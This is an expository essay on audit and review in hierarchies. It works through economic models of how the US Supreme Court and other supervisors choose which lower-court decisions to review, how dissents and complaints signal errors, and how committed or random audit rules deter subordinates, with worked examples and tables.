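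- αq² if B has a strong argument and the court that adopted M found both arguments;
- α(1−q)² if B has a strong argument and the court that adopted M found neither;
- 1 − α if B has no strong argument and the court that adopted M missed the argument for A.

These add up to 1 − 2qα + 2q²α. If the Supreme Court opens the M file and sees both arguments, it imposes M and is certainly right. If the file is empty, it imposes A, which is wrong only if B has an argument that both courts missed. That mistake would now affect both courts and cost 2L. The expected loss after a review is therefore 2L × α(1−q)² / (1 − 2qα + 2q²α), and the Supreme Court should review M if

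c < L[1 − 2α(1−q)² / (1 − 2qα + 2q²α)]

In the example, the three weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, or 12.5%, 12.5% and 75% after dividing by their sum. The threshold is 0.75L. Reviewing A instead would be worth less, since the Supreme Court already knows what is in that file. Beim's model therefore implies that when decisions conflict, the Court should review the ambiguous one.

The Supreme Court usually rules against the lower court it reviews. In the example, it finds an empty file and rejects M seven times out of eight. Kastellec, summarising a 2016 version of the paper, likewise says the general result is that the Supreme Court mostly reviews cases from the side it then rules against, because those cases are the most informative. A reversal in this model is not a sign of disobedience, since the lower court usually just had less information.

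### How much of the gain comes from reading

The 0.75L combines two benefits, because a review lets the Supreme Court both read a file and end the disagreement. If the Court could impose A on both courts without reading any file, it would be wrong with probability 0.25. A mistake in both courts means a loss of 2L, so the expected loss would be 0.5L. Doing nothing leads to a loss of L, so imposing A unread would gain 0.5L.

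Reading the M file adds the other 0.25L, because there is a one in eight chance that it contains both arguments, in which case the Supreme Court avoids imposing the wrong doctrine on two courts. So two-thirds of the review's value does not depend on what the Supreme Court learns from the evidence.

The division depends heavily on how thorough the lower courts are.

| Chance q of finding an argument that exists | Gain from imposing A unread | Further gain from reading the M file |
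|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29L | 0.01L |
| 0.5 | 0.50L | 0.25L |
| 0.9 | 0.29L | 0.70L |

When the lower courts find little, their files have little to teach. When they find nearly everything, an M next to an A means that one of them has made a rare slip, and the M file almost always shows which. It seems odd at first that the best subordinates' files should be the most worth reading, but they are the ones with something in them. (Thorough courts also disagree less often, so there are fewer such files to read.)

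Learning therefore explains which case the Supreme Court should review better than it explains whether the court should review one at all. Reviewing either case would give the court 0.5L from ending the conflict, but only the M case would add 0.25L from learning, so learning always determines which of the two is the better choice. It determines whether a review is worthwhile only if c is between 0.5L and 0.75L. If c is below 0.5L, the court would review a case even if it learned nothing from it.

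The Supreme Court can only get the two benefits together. Beim and Rader (2021) point out in *Ideology, Certiorari, and the Development of Doctrine* that it has to choose from the cases that litigants bring to it. Most supervisors have more freedom. A head office whose branches apply different rules can send out a circular without reading any file, so it should compare the cost of reading with 0.25L.

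The supervisor might not need to read anything more than a ticked box. Since the subordinates share its aims, they have no reason to mislead it about why they chose M. If the reporting form had separate boxes for "strong arguments on both sides" and "no strong argument on either side", the supervisor would get the whole 0.25L from the subordinate's tick. The opinions that appeals courts publish often provide the same information. The case for auditing ambiguous decisions is strongest where reports leave no room for reasons, or where the supervisor has doubts about the reasons it receives.

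### Mistakes that the files don't show

With no reviews, the expected loss in the example is 0.64L per question. If reviews take few enough resources for the Supreme Court to hear every conflict, the loss falls to 0.36L, not counting those resources. Pairs of courts that agreed account for 0.28L of the remaining loss, most of it from pairs that both chose M because they missed the only strong argument.

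Further reading cannot help with these mistakes, but someone outside the court may know about them. Kastellec describes a 1995 model by Steven Shavell in which every judge wants the correct outcome and the litigants know more about the facts than the judges do. Suppose a losing litigant stands to gain 100 from a reversal, and the chance of reversal is 60% if the court was wrong and 10% if it was right. An appeal is then worth 60 to a litigant who should have won and 10 to one who should have lost. If appealing costs 30, only litigants who should have won will appeal, so the appeals court sees only the mistakes. Shavell shows that relying on litigants is better than reviewing decisions at random.

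Such sorting can break down when overburdened trial courts make so many mistakes that litigants who deserved to lose start to appeal as well, according to a 2006 model by Cameron and Kornhauser that Kastellec also summarises. A single appeals court can then be swamped. In the model, adding a second appeals court above it solves the problem completely, because litigants who deserved to lose expect the top court to undo any lucky win and so don't appeal.

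This suits ordinary disputes, where the loser often knows whether the court got the facts wrong. It helps less when the court is choosing between doctrines. A litigant has every reason to look for an argument the court missed, but has no special knowledge of which rule would be best for the country.

### When one court leans to one side

Beim also considers the case where one of the two lower courts is biased towards A and the Supreme Court knows this. The biased court adopts M instead of B when its file contains only an argument for B, and otherwise decides as before. M from this court can now result from a third kind of file, one with a strong argument for B.

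A review can now be worthwhile even when the courts agree. With the same α and q, if both courts adopt M, there is a 13% chance that the leaning court's file contains an argument for B alone. Finding one would make B 75% likely to be right, and the Supreme Court would impose B on both courts. Without reading the file, it would have left M in place, so the review's entire value of 0.13L comes from what the file reveals. The other court's file is still not worth opening.

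Reviews therefore become much more common when they impose little burden. If the burden of a review is 0.1L, the Supreme Court reviews 34% of questions when neither court is biased and 93% when one is, leaving unreviewed only those on which both courts chose A.

The more interesting pair is M from the leaning court and A from the other. The leaning court would have liked to adopt A too, so its M deserves some attention. Reviewing it is worth 0.78L, slightly more than the 0.75L for an unbiased court, and 0.44L of that now comes from reading. The Supreme Court upholds M in 22% of these reviews, compared with 12.5% for an unbiased court. In half of the cases where it upholds M, the leaning court had seen only an argument for B and moved to M out of bias. The other court's A shows that there is also a strong argument for A, so M is right after all.

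A supervisor who knows a subordinate's bias can thus learn a good deal from a decision that goes against it. Appeals courts show a similar pattern. Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, collected more than 1,300 decisions on legal questions that were new to the court deciding them. Greater ideological distance between an earlier court and a later one made disagreement more likely when the earlier court had decided in line with its bias relative to the later one, and less likely when it had decided against that bias.

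The leaning court in this example does not try to avoid review. If it minded being reversed, it would have to consider which decisions attract attention, and the supervisor would have to account for that.

### Courts that watch one another

The formula for A and M assumes the two decisions are independent, but appeals courts read each other's decisions. In Taboni's data, appeals courts split on 35% of new questions, and the pattern of agreement over time doesn't fit a model in which they ignore one another.

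Suppose that in the unbiased example the second court sees the first court's decision before making its own. If the first court adopted A, the second knows that A has a strong argument and only needs to check whether B has one. It adopts M if it finds one and A if it doesn't. A followed by M therefore proves that M is right, and the Supreme Court can impose M without reviewing the file. If the first court adopted M and the second A, the first file is still ambiguous, and reviewing it is worth 0.75L as before. The order of the decisions now matters as much as their content, and a supervisor who ignored the order would sometimes review a file when it could have inferred what the file shows.

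In this version, watching does no harm. Conflicts fall from 34% of questions to 20%, and the courts never split between A and B, because a court that has seen one and found an argument for the other chooses M. When both courts choose A, they have an 86% chance of being right, the same as when they decided separately.

This depends on hard evidence, since one strong argument for B is enough to make the second court depart from A. If courts have only weak impressions of which rule is better, an information cascade can start instead. *Stampede to Judgement* (1999) applies this idea to appeals courts, which may rely more and more on earlier decisions and less on their own information. In its example, six appeals courts had found a law constitutional before the Supreme Court struck down one of its basic provisions.

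The article also points out that lower courts may keep following a wrong decision because the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which those courts agree. Beim's model gives a good reason not to review such questions, but only if each court examined the question independently. A supervisor who sees six matching decisions should first find out how many of the six subordinates had seen the others' decisions before making their own.

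Counting decisions can mislead in Beim's model too. At α = 0.4 and q = 0.5, A is 75% likely to be right after one A and one M, and still 75% likely after one A and ten Ms. A thorough look produces M half the time whether both sides have a strong argument or only A does, so further Ms don't help tell the two cases apart. At q = 0.9 the count matters, and one A and two Ms make M 82% likely to be right. Kastellec cites a study by Lindquist and Klein which found that the justices tend to side with the majority of appeals courts when they resolve a conflict. Siding with the majority would be sensible if the lower courts missed few strong arguments, but a mistake if they missed half of them.

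### Testing the theory on court records

The closest match to M in court records is a mixed decision, which is liberal in some respects and conservative in others. If the Supreme Court reviews cases to learn, it should review mixed decisions more often than either liberal or conservative ones.

A purely ideological explanation predicts a different order. Beim and Rader cite several studies that found that a conservative Supreme Court reviews a disproportionate number of liberal decisions. If the Court simply reviewed decisions it disliked, its review rate for mixed decisions should fall between the rates for liberal and conservative ones.

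Even if the Supreme Court reviewed mixed decisions most often, the reason could simply be that a mixed decision has two losers who might seek review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss for the conservative side leads to review 3% of the time and a loss for the liberal side 2% of the time. If both chances apply independently to a mixed decision, the Court will review 4.9% of mixed decisions, more than of either other kind, even if it isn't trying to learn anything. These assumptions favor this explanation, since a party that lost on only one point out of three may not seek review.

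Complexity would have the same effect. A case with five issues is more likely to end in a mixed decision than a case with one, and it also gives the Supreme Court five issues it might want to settle. The litigants' resources may matter too. *Splitting the Difference*, Lindquist, Martinek and Hettinger's study of why appeals courts reach mixed outcomes, draws partly on the theory that litigants with more resources do better in court. If so, a contest between two rich litigants could easily end in a mixed decision, and both could then afford excellent lawyers to seek further review.

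A mixed decision also differs somewhat from M in the model, which is a moderate answer to one question. A court that gives a firmly liberal answer to one question and a firmly conservative answer to another has made a mixed decision, but neither answer is ambiguous, and by Beim's reasoning each reveals the evidence behind it.

A sharper test would be whether mixed decisions (Ms) attract extra review only when they conflict with another court's decision. Under the learning explanation, the Supreme Court should review an M that conflicts with an A or a B, and leave alone an M that matches another M. In the worked example, it reviews 24% of all Ms and 3% of the other decisions, and every reviewed M is in a conflict. Complexity, rich litigants and a second loser should all raise the review rate whether or not another court has disagreed, so finding extra review only in conflicts would make the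 learning explanation look much stronger.

The Supreme Court reverses more of the decisions it reviews than it affirms, which, as Kastellec notes, fits Beim's result well. But a Supreme Court that looked for disobedience would also reverse most of what it reviewed, so this pattern doesn't favor one theory over the other.

Beim's later work with Kelly Rader suggests that the Supreme Court is more interested in imposing doctrine than in reading files. They followed 137 conflicts between appeals courts that began between 2005 and 2013, of which the Supreme Court had resolved 43 by 2015. For each conflict they measured polarisation, meaning the gap between the share of Democratic appointees and the share of Republican appointees who took a given side. In a dispute over a ban on affirmative action in college admissions, every Democratic appointee took one side and only 9% of the Republican appointees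 joined them, giving a score of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.38.

The Supreme Court was more likely to resolve a polarised conflict. Beim and Rader's 2021 draft reports that the odds rise by 10% when polarisation moves from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, but its coefficient implies a rise of nearly 90%. They explain that such a conflict gives the justices an easy way to make policy, because one side has already worked out the doctrine the justices prefer, and adopting it also gets rid of the one they dislike.

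They also found that the Supreme Court preferred lopsided conflicts, in which many more appeals courts had taken one side than the other. A theory of learning does not easily explain this preference, because there is usually less left to find out when most courts have reached the same answer after looking for themselves. The preference makes sense if the Court's aim is to bring a few stragglers into line. Both estimates are only slightly more than twice their standard errors, so neither finding is secure. But they fit the worked example, in which most of the gain from a review existed before anyone opened the file.

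## Which case should be audited when subordinates want different decisions?

A subordinate who wants a different decision from the supervisor may know what the supervisor would choose, decide otherwise, and hope that nobody reads the file. This gives the supervisor a reason to read it that didn't arise in Beim's model. Cameron and colleagues model this for one type of American case, in which a court decides whether prosecutors may use items that the police seized in a search. The court should exclude the items if the search was too intrusive, but judges disagree about how much intrusion is acceptable.

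### Two courts and one line

Each case is a point x on a line that runs from mild searches to very intrusive ones. The public part of x, written x̂, includes facts such as whether the police searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant. The rest, t, includes facts that emerge only from the testimony, such as whether the police had good grounds for suspicion, and x = x̂ + t. The lower court hears the testimony and knows x. The higher court sees only x̂ and the lower court's decision, but it can spend resources k to learn t and then impose the decision it prefers.

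Each court wants to exclude the items if x is at or above its cut-point. Suppose the lower court is more liberal, so its cut-point x_L is below the higher court's x_H. Both courts want to admit the items if x is below x_L and to exclude them if x is at or above x_H. If x is at least x_L but below x_H, only the lower court wants to exclude them. Each court loses 1 if the final decision is wrong by its own standard, and the lower court loses a further ε if the higher court reverses it. The Supreme Court can't dismiss, promote or fine a judge, so ε is mostly embarrassment in front of colleagues.

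If the lower court admits the items, the higher court does not need to audit the case. The lower court would never admit them when x is at or above x_H, because both courts want exclusion there and excluding carries no risk. An admission therefore means that x is below x_H, where the higher court wants admission too. Reviewing the file might show whether the lower court admitted the items willingly or for fear of reversal, but neither finding would change the higher court's decision. Cameron and colleagues call this the "Nixon goes to China" principle, because if even a committed cold warrior makes the trip, it must be time for a new policy.

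An exclusion is harder to interpret, because it could come from a disputed case or from one where both courts want exclusion. Let μ be the probability that the case is disputed, given x̂ and the exclusion. A review saves the higher court a loss of 1 with probability μ, so V = μ, and reviewing is worthwhile if μ > k. If the public facts look bad enough for the police, μ is below k even when the lower court excludes the items in every disputed case. The higher court then never reviews an exclusion, so the lower court's exclusions in disputed cases stand.

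For milder-looking searches, neither court can settle on a fixed policy. If the higher court reviewed every exclusion, the lower court would admit the evidence in every disputed case, and the higher court would find nothing to correct. If the higher court then stopped reviewing, the lower court would exclude the evidence in all of those cases, and reviewing would be worthwhile again. In the only stable arrangement, both courts randomise, each with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its two options.

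- In a disputed case, the lower court loses 1 for certain if it admits the items. If it excludes them, it loses 1 + ε with the probability of review r, and otherwise nothing. These are equal when r = 1/(1 + ε).
- After an exclusion, the higher court loses k if it reviews and μ on average if it doesn't. The lower court therefore excludes in disputed cases just often enough to make μ equal to k.

In Cameron and colleagues' example, the cut-points are 0 and 1, k and ε are both ½, and t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher court reviews an exclusion with probability 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. It stops reviewing when x̂ is so high that fewer than half of exclusions would be disputed even if the lower court always followed its own cut-point. The disputed share, P(0 ≤ x < 1) / P(x ≥ 0), falls to ½ at an x̂ of about 0.69.

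| Observed intrusiveness x̂ | Chance that the lower court excludes in a disputed case | Chance of review after an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17% | 67% |
| 0 | 46% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 67% |
| 0.69 or more | 100% | 0 |

The reviews themselves bring the higher court no net gain. Take 1,000 cases with x̂ = 0.3, in 376 of which the two courts want different decisions. The lower court would exclude the items in all 376 if there were no threat of review, but under the threat it admits them in 134 and excludes them in 242. It also excludes the items in another 242 cases where both courts want exclusion. The higher court reviews two-thirds of these 484 exclusions and corrects 161 decisions, a gain equal to the cost of the reviews. Its net gain therefore comes entirely from the 134 cases in which the lower court gave in, none of which it reviews.

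Surprisingly, a greater fear of reversal doesn't make the lower court give in more often. It lowers the review rate needed to keep the lower court indifferent, but how often that court gives in depends on k. If k falls from ½ to ¼, the lower court excludes in 21% of disputed cases at x̂ = 0.3, down from 64%. A supervisor who could fix a review rate in advance and keep to it would have better options. If the courts were closer together, with the lower court's cut-point at 0.5 instead of 0, fewer cases would be in dispute, and reviews would stop at an x̂ of about −0.07.

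This assumes that the supervisor knows which way the subordinate leans and that the subordinate makes no honest mistakes. A liberal court that misread the testimony might admit items from an outrageous search, and a supervisor who relied on the Nixon principle would never discover the mistake.

### What the Supreme Court did with search cases

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 appeals court decisions from January 1972 to September 1986 in which the loser asked the Supreme Court for review. The Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger was consistently conservative on criminal justice, and most appeals court panels were probably more liberal, so a decision to exclude evidence was the suspicious one.

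| Appeals court's decision | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|
| Admitted the items | Near zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded them, liberal court | About 50% |
| Excluded them, more conservative court, milder search | About 50% |
| Excluded them, more conservative court, intrusive search | About 18% |

This is close to what the model predicts. For liberal courts, the point at which reviews stop could lie beyond any search in the data, so a constant 50% is consistent with the theory. Under the formula, that figure would mean that reversal hurts a judge about as much as one wrongly decided case.

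The percentages depend heavily on the sample weights. The Supreme Court takes so few cases that a random sample of more than 1,100 search decisions from 1961 to 1990 contained only 18 that it had reviewed. Cameron and colleagues therefore added all the other appeals court search cases that the Court had reviewed. Reviewed cases then made up about 27% of the final sample, compared with only 5% of the appealed cases in the random sample. To correct for this, they weighted each reviewed case by 0.05/0.27, or 0.19, and each unreviewed case by 0.95/0.73, or 1.3.

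An unreviewed case therefore counts about seven times as much as a reviewed one. An estimate of 50% means the sample had about seven reviewed exclusions for every unreviewed one. If a group had 28 reviewed cases and 4 unreviewed ones, one more unreviewed case would lower the estimate from 50% to 44%. The standard error for the 50% figure implies a range of roughly 23% to 77%.

The difference between admissions and exclusions is still much too large to be due to chance. The drop from 50% to 18% is less certain, because it is less than twice its standard error and depends on a weak measure of ideology. Cameron and colleagues scored each judge on region, religion, appointing president, and earlier work as a prosecutor or judge. They used only the score of the judge who wrote the opinion, because scoring all three panel members would have meant dropping more than a third of the cases.

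I would worry more about who asks for review.

When a lower court admits evidence, the petition comes from the defendant, who may be facing prison and has little to lose by asking for review. When the court excludes evidence, the petition comes from the government, which can save its petitions for strong cases. Cameron and colleagues note that review is much more likely when the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, is involved, perhaps because this makes a case easier to assess. Their regressions don't include the Solicitor General's involvement, so some of the difference may reflect the government's choice of cases rather than the Court's suspicion of liberal judges.

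### Dissents

People other than the decision-maker often know the evidence, and some of them have reason to speak up. Most federal appeals go to a panel of three judges, and a judge who loses the vote can publish a dissent. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) models the dissenter as a whistleblower who wants a higher court to reverse the majority. In the model, the higher court learns the facts if it reviews the case, so a false alarm would achieve nothing and every dissent is truthful.

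Even truthful dissents lose force if a judge dissents too often. In this model, a wrong decision does more harm the further the case is from a court's cut-point, and the lower court doesn't know how burdensome the higher court will find a review. A judge who dissents only from the worst decisions gives the higher court a strong reason to review them. If the judge also dissents from marginal ones, a dissent signals a less serious error on average, so the higher court is less likely to respond to it and the majority has less reason to fear a review.

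The table uses the cut-points and costs from their numerical example, with cases spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lower court's cut-point is 0 and the higher court's is 0.8, so they disagree on 80% of cases.

| When the third judge would dissent | Share of all cases in which the majority defies the higher court | Chance that a dissent leads to review |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | – |
| Only if x is below 0.44 | 36% | 36% |
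| In every case of defiance | 52% | 26% |

In the middle row, the majority gives in whenever it expects a dissent, so nobody ever dissents. A supervisor who hears no complaints may therefore have either an excellent whistleblower or a useless one. Beim and colleagues also show that even a whistleblower who shares the higher court's preferences and costs will dissent too often. The majority has already decided by then, so the dissenter considers only the current case, not the effect on later majorities.

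In *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015) tested a related prediction on 5,589 panel decisions from 1986 to 2002. The judges of a circuit, or regional appeals court, can vote as a group to rehear a panel's case, but do so only about 1% of the time. If dissents are more persuasive when rare, the most persuasive dissenter should be a judge who usually agrees with the majority.

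The data support this for suspicious decisions, meaning those that went the way the panel leaned relative to the full circuit. A dissent by a judge whose ideology matched the majority's led to a rehearing 17% of the time, compared with 3% when the dissenter was ideologically furthest from the majority. A dissent raised the chance of rehearing a suspicious decision from 5% to 51% when the panel was as far as possible from the full circuit, and from 0.3% to 4% when the two were closely aligned.

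The dissenter's ideology made no difference when the decision went against the panel's leaning, which suggests that the first pattern reflects defiance and not just legal errors. If a dissent from a like-minded colleague mattered only because it indicated a legal error, the dissenter's ideology should have mattered in those decisions too, since they should also contain errors.

The theory predicts reversals less well. It implies that the full circuit should reverse every suspicious decision it rehears after a whistleblower's dissent, but the circuits let some of them stand. Judges also dissent on principle or over technical points, and some dissented from decisions the full circuit had no reason to suspect. The ideology scores are based on the politics of the appointing president and home-state senators, so they may also misplace judges within the same party. A supervisor should therefore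 consider who is objecting, and to what kind of decision, before treating an objection as a sign of disobedience.

### Losing parties and other complainants

Losing litigants are another source of information in Shavell's model of appeals, *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). Shavell also uses their knowledge of mistakes to explain why legal systems let them start the review instead of leaving that choice to the higher court.

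Edward Schwartz questioned this reasoning in *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. According to Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, the dispute was about whether appeals judges should consider only what happened at trial or also draw an inference from the fact that somebody appealed. In the earlier example, where a reversal was worth 100 and an appeal cost 30, only litigants who should have won would appeal. A judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reading the file. But then every loser would pay 30 to gain a certain 100, and an appeal would no longer indicate a mistake. Appeals separate mistaken decisions from correct ones only as long as the judge's ruling depends on the file.

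Appeals can also discipline a biased judge. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the possibility of appeal leads adjudicators to avoid decisions that depart too far from socially desirable ones. If they can predict which decisions would provoke an appeal, decisions improve with few actual appeals. As with dissents, a low number of appeals could mean either that judges are behaving well or that nobody takes the threat of appeal seriously.

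Outside the courts, a supervisor can choose between waiting for complaints and looking for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz, writing in 1984 about how Congress oversees agencies, called these methods "fire alarms" and "police patrols". As Beim and colleagues summarise the argument, it is often more efficient for Congress to wait for citizens and interest groups to complain.

Complaints are one-sided, however. A bank that audits only when a customer complains will hear from sound applicants whom an officer refused, but not from the officer's friends who received loans they couldn't repay. Complaints therefore help the bank find bad decisions when the officer leans towards caution. If the officer leans towards generosity, no applicant has reason to complain about the bad decisions, and the bank has to look for them itself.

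Complainants can also lose credibility by complaining too often. Beim and colleagues suggest this is one reason the Supreme Court pays more attention to the Solicitor General and to interest groups than to dissenting judges, who publish hundreds of dissents a year. The Solicitor General's office also has very good lawyers, so the rarity of its complaints may not be the main reason.

### Why more disagreement need not mean more review

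In Cameron and colleagues' model, a more distant lower court never faces less review than a closer one, other things equal. *Rule Creation in a Political Hierarchy* (Carrubba and Clark 2012) reaches a different conclusion by letting the lower court choose a legal rule as well as decide the case. The higher court sees both before choosing whether to review. It wants the right decision, but it also suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the lower court's rule and its own ideal.

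A lower court can now give the higher court the decision it wants in exchange for writing a rule closer to the one the lower court prefers. If the higher court is sure that it agrees with the decision, it will accept any rule within √k of its own ideal. When k is 0.25, for example, the rule can be up to 0.5 away.

This weakens the Nixon principle, because a decision against the lower court's leaning may come with a rule that the higher court wants to change. Carrubba and Clark give the example of *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), which began when a police officer stopped a car just to check the driver's registration and saw marijuana on the floor. The Delaware Supreme Court excluded the marijuana. The US Supreme Court agreed with the exclusion but took the case anyway and set a rule that protected privacy more broadly.

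If the lower court is also unsure how burdensome the higher court finds a review, the chance of review first falls and then rises as the courts' preferences grow further apart. A lower court whose preferences are fairly close may gamble on getting its preferred decision past the higher court. One that is further away may do better to avoid review by conceding the decision and writing a rule the higher court will just tolerate. A very distant court is tempted to write a rule the higher court won't tolerate, so reviews resume.

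Carrubba and Clark looked for this pattern in appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1996, together with decisions that the Supreme Court had reviewed. Review fell and then rose with ideological distance. The estimate for the fall is about twice its standard error, but the estimate for the term that produces the rise is only about one and a half times its standard error. The rise begins at a distance of about 0.44, and the average distance in the data is 0.27, so relatively few cases bear on it. The evidence for a matching rise and fall in reversals is weaker still. These results are a reason to doubt that distance alone is a good guide to which subordinates to audit, but they don't establish the pattern.

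A dissent predicted review much more strongly than distance did. For a court at the average distance, a dissent raised the estimated chance of review from 2% to 9%.

### Discipline or learning?

Several of these patterns are as consistent with a supervisor who wants to learn as with one who wants to discipline subordinates. A dissent may expose defiance, or it may show that a question is hard. Reversals are common under both explanations. Badawi and Baker (2015), in *Appellate lawmaking in a judicial hierarchy*, add that a single review can serve both purposes, because correcting a trial court also gives the appeals court a chance to set a precedent. The precedent changes how trial courts decide later cases, and therefore which of their decisions the appeals court needs to check.

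The direction of the decisions under review is better evidence of whether the Supreme Court reviews cases to discipline lower courts or to learn. If lower courts shared its aims, the Court would have no reason to review liberal decisions more often than conservative ones. The Burger Court's neglect of decisions that admitted evidence therefore suggests discipline, unless the government's choice of petitions explains it. Extra review of mixed decisions would suggest learning.

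A better test would look at decisions that went against a court's known leaning. A supervisor interested only in discipline should ignore all of them, while one who wants to learn should still review some, especially when, as in the earlier example of the leaning court that chose M, another court has decided the same question differently. Cameron and colleagues deliberately excluded conflicts between courts and the creation of new doctrine from their model, so their results don't settle this.

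Which case should be audited may also depend on the court. Beim and colleagues note that full circuits rehear cases largely to correct errors, whereas the Supreme Court focuses on making law. Evidence of discipline within a circuit therefore reveals little about the Supreme Court's motives.

Records of which cases a court reviewed can't show whether discipline works, because its benefits come from cases that nobody reviews. Testing it requires seeing whether subordinates decide differently when they expect a review. Beim and colleagues cite findings by Kim and by Kastellec that panels' votes depend on where the panel stands relative to its full circuit. By contrast, Carrubba and Clark cite Klein's finding that appeals judges facing a new legal question are not influenced by what they expect the Supreme Court to prefer. Carrubba and Clark also warn that a lower court's rules will follow its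 own ideology whether or not it worries about review, so a correlation between rules and ideology can't show that judges ignore the threat of review.

Review is so rare that general deterrence is hard to believe in. By Cameron and colleagues' formula, a uniform 1% chance of review would deter a judge only if reversal hurt 99 times as much as a wrong decision. But a distant panel that provokes a dissent has about a 51% chance of being reviewed, so reversal would need to hurt only about as much as a wrong decision. Review probably disciplines judges, if it does so at all, because they can tell which of their decisions are likely to be reviewed.

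## Should the audit rule be announced in advance, and should it be random?

In the model of search cases, the higher court chose whether to review each case after seeing the lower court's decision, and the lower court often defied the higher court. A supervisor can do much better with commitment, meaning the ability to fix an audit rule in advance and keep to it. But the best rule usually includes audits that the supervisor will later not want to carry out.

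### The smallest rate that deters

Suppose a subordinate gains g by deciding against the supervisor's wishes and keeps it if nobody audits the decision. If an audit catches the subordinate, they lose F instead. With an audit probability of p, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pF on average, and honesty brings 0. Cheating therefore stops paying once

p ≥ g / (g + F)

To deter an officer who would gain $1,000 by approving a friend's unsound loan, and would lose $4,000 if caught, a supervisor needs an audit rate of at least 20%. If the loss were $9,000, 10% would be enough. Audits that sometimes miss the problem have to be more frequent. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, divides the threshold by d, the chance that an audit detects a violation. If d is one half, deterring the officer who would lose $4,000 takes a 40% audit rate, and if d is below 20%, even auditing every file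 won't deter them.

The subordinate is indifferent between lying and telling the truth at exactly the threshold, so the supervisor should audit slightly more. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which crossing the threshold can greatly increase the payoff. Half the applicants for a benefit qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and a false claim to the higher payment carries a penalty of 4. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 gains 1 if the lie goes undetected and ends up 3 worse off if an audit exposes it, so the threshold is an audit probability of 1/4. Just below that probability, all the applicants who qualify for 1 lie and the agency's payoff is about 0.25 per applicant, while just above it they all tell the truth and the payoff is about 1.88.

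In the search cases, the formula gives two-thirds, the same rate at which the higher court reviewed exclusions when it could not commit in advance. But commitment changes how the lower court responds. Of the same 1,000 cases, 376 are in dispute, and in 242 both courts want to exclude the evidence. Suppose the higher court can promise to review just over two-thirds of all exclusions.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
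|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases in which the lower court gives in | 134 | 376 |
| Exclusions | 484 | 242 |
| Reviews | 323 | 161 |
| Decisions corrected | 161 | 0 |
| Net gain to the higher court | 134 | 295 |

When the higher court commits to an audit rule in advance, it reviews half as many cases as it does without commitment and gains more than twice as much, but it never finds a decision to correct. When audits deter all mistakes, they find none, so the number of mistakes they uncover doesn't measure their value. An outsider who judged the reviews by that number would call the policy without commitment a success and abolish the one with commitment.

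### Keeping the promise

Once the lower court has given in, the higher court would like to skip those 161 reviews. If the lower court expects the higher court to skip them, the outcome returns to the one in the first column of the table.

One remedy is to delegate the audits. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that can't commit to a full policy for auditing income tax. If it hands authority over audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals, it can do as well as it would with full commitment. It does worse if it keeps the authority and commits directly to the same totals.

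Honest mistakes also make the promise easier to keep. In the model, every exclusion is correct once the lower court has given in. But real files contain mistakes, and the corrections a supervisor expects to make offset part of the effort of each audit, so the supervisor has less to gain by breaking the promise.

The supervisor should announce the audit rate, but usually not which applications will be audited. An officer who knows that head office reads every fifth application can cheat safely on the other four. If head office instead picks a fifth of the applications at random after the officer has decided, each one has a 20% chance of being audited.

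### Which reports to verify

Economists have studied audit rules that are committed to in advance mainly for subordinates who report a fact, such as their profit or income, and then pay an amount that depends on the report. This field is called costly state verification, after Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*.

In one interpretation of Townsend's model, an investor finances a firm and can't see its profit without an audit. All unaudited reports must lead to the same payment, because otherwise the firm would report whatever profit led to the smallest one. The firm can therefore pay less only if it submits to an audit. Townsend shows that under the best contract, the investor audits the firm if its profit is below some cutoff, and not otherwise. This resembles ordinary debt, where the borrower either pays a fixed sum or goes bankrupt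 and has its books inspected.

The result assumes that audits never err, that the firm dislikes risk, and that the contract either requires or rules out an audit for each possible report. With a fixed cost per audit, Townsend's proof also assumes that the investor is indifferent to risk.

Townsend then shows that auditing at random can be better for both sides. Suppose the firm makes 100 in a good year and owes the investor 50, and makes 20 in a bad year and owes 10. A firm that reports a good year as bad pays 10 instead of 50, so it gains 40. If an audit exposes it and the investor takes everything, it loses the 50 it could have kept by reporting honestly. The formula gives 40/90, so auditing 44% of bad-year reports is enough to keep a risk-neutral firm honest, and a risk-averse firm needs even fewer audits. Auditing every bad-year report would therefore waste more than half the money spent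 on audits.

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) assume that a subordinate can't pay more than they have. Without a limit on penalties, the supervisor could make audits as rare as they liked by making the penalties harsh enough. Border and Sobel also assume that both sides are risk-neutral and that the supervisor never makes a net payment to the subordinate. The supervisor could be a head office that collects money from its divisions, each of which knows its own wealth.

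They find that the best rules audit low reports more often than high ones and never audit the highest. In their numerical example an audit costs 1, and this is the rule that raises the most money after audit costs:

| Division's wealth | Share of divisions | Payment with no audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
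| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | – |

A division caught lying in an audit loses everything. A division with 3 keeps 0.8 if it is honest. If it reports 2, it keeps 1 with probability 0.8, and if it reports 1, it keeps 2 with probability 0.4. Either lie also leaves it with 0.8 on average, so it can't gain by lying. Head office collects an average of 1.45 per division and spends 0.35 on audits, which leaves 1.10. If it had to audit each kind of report always or never, the most it could have left would be 1.00, which it could also get by asking every division for 1 and auditing nobody.

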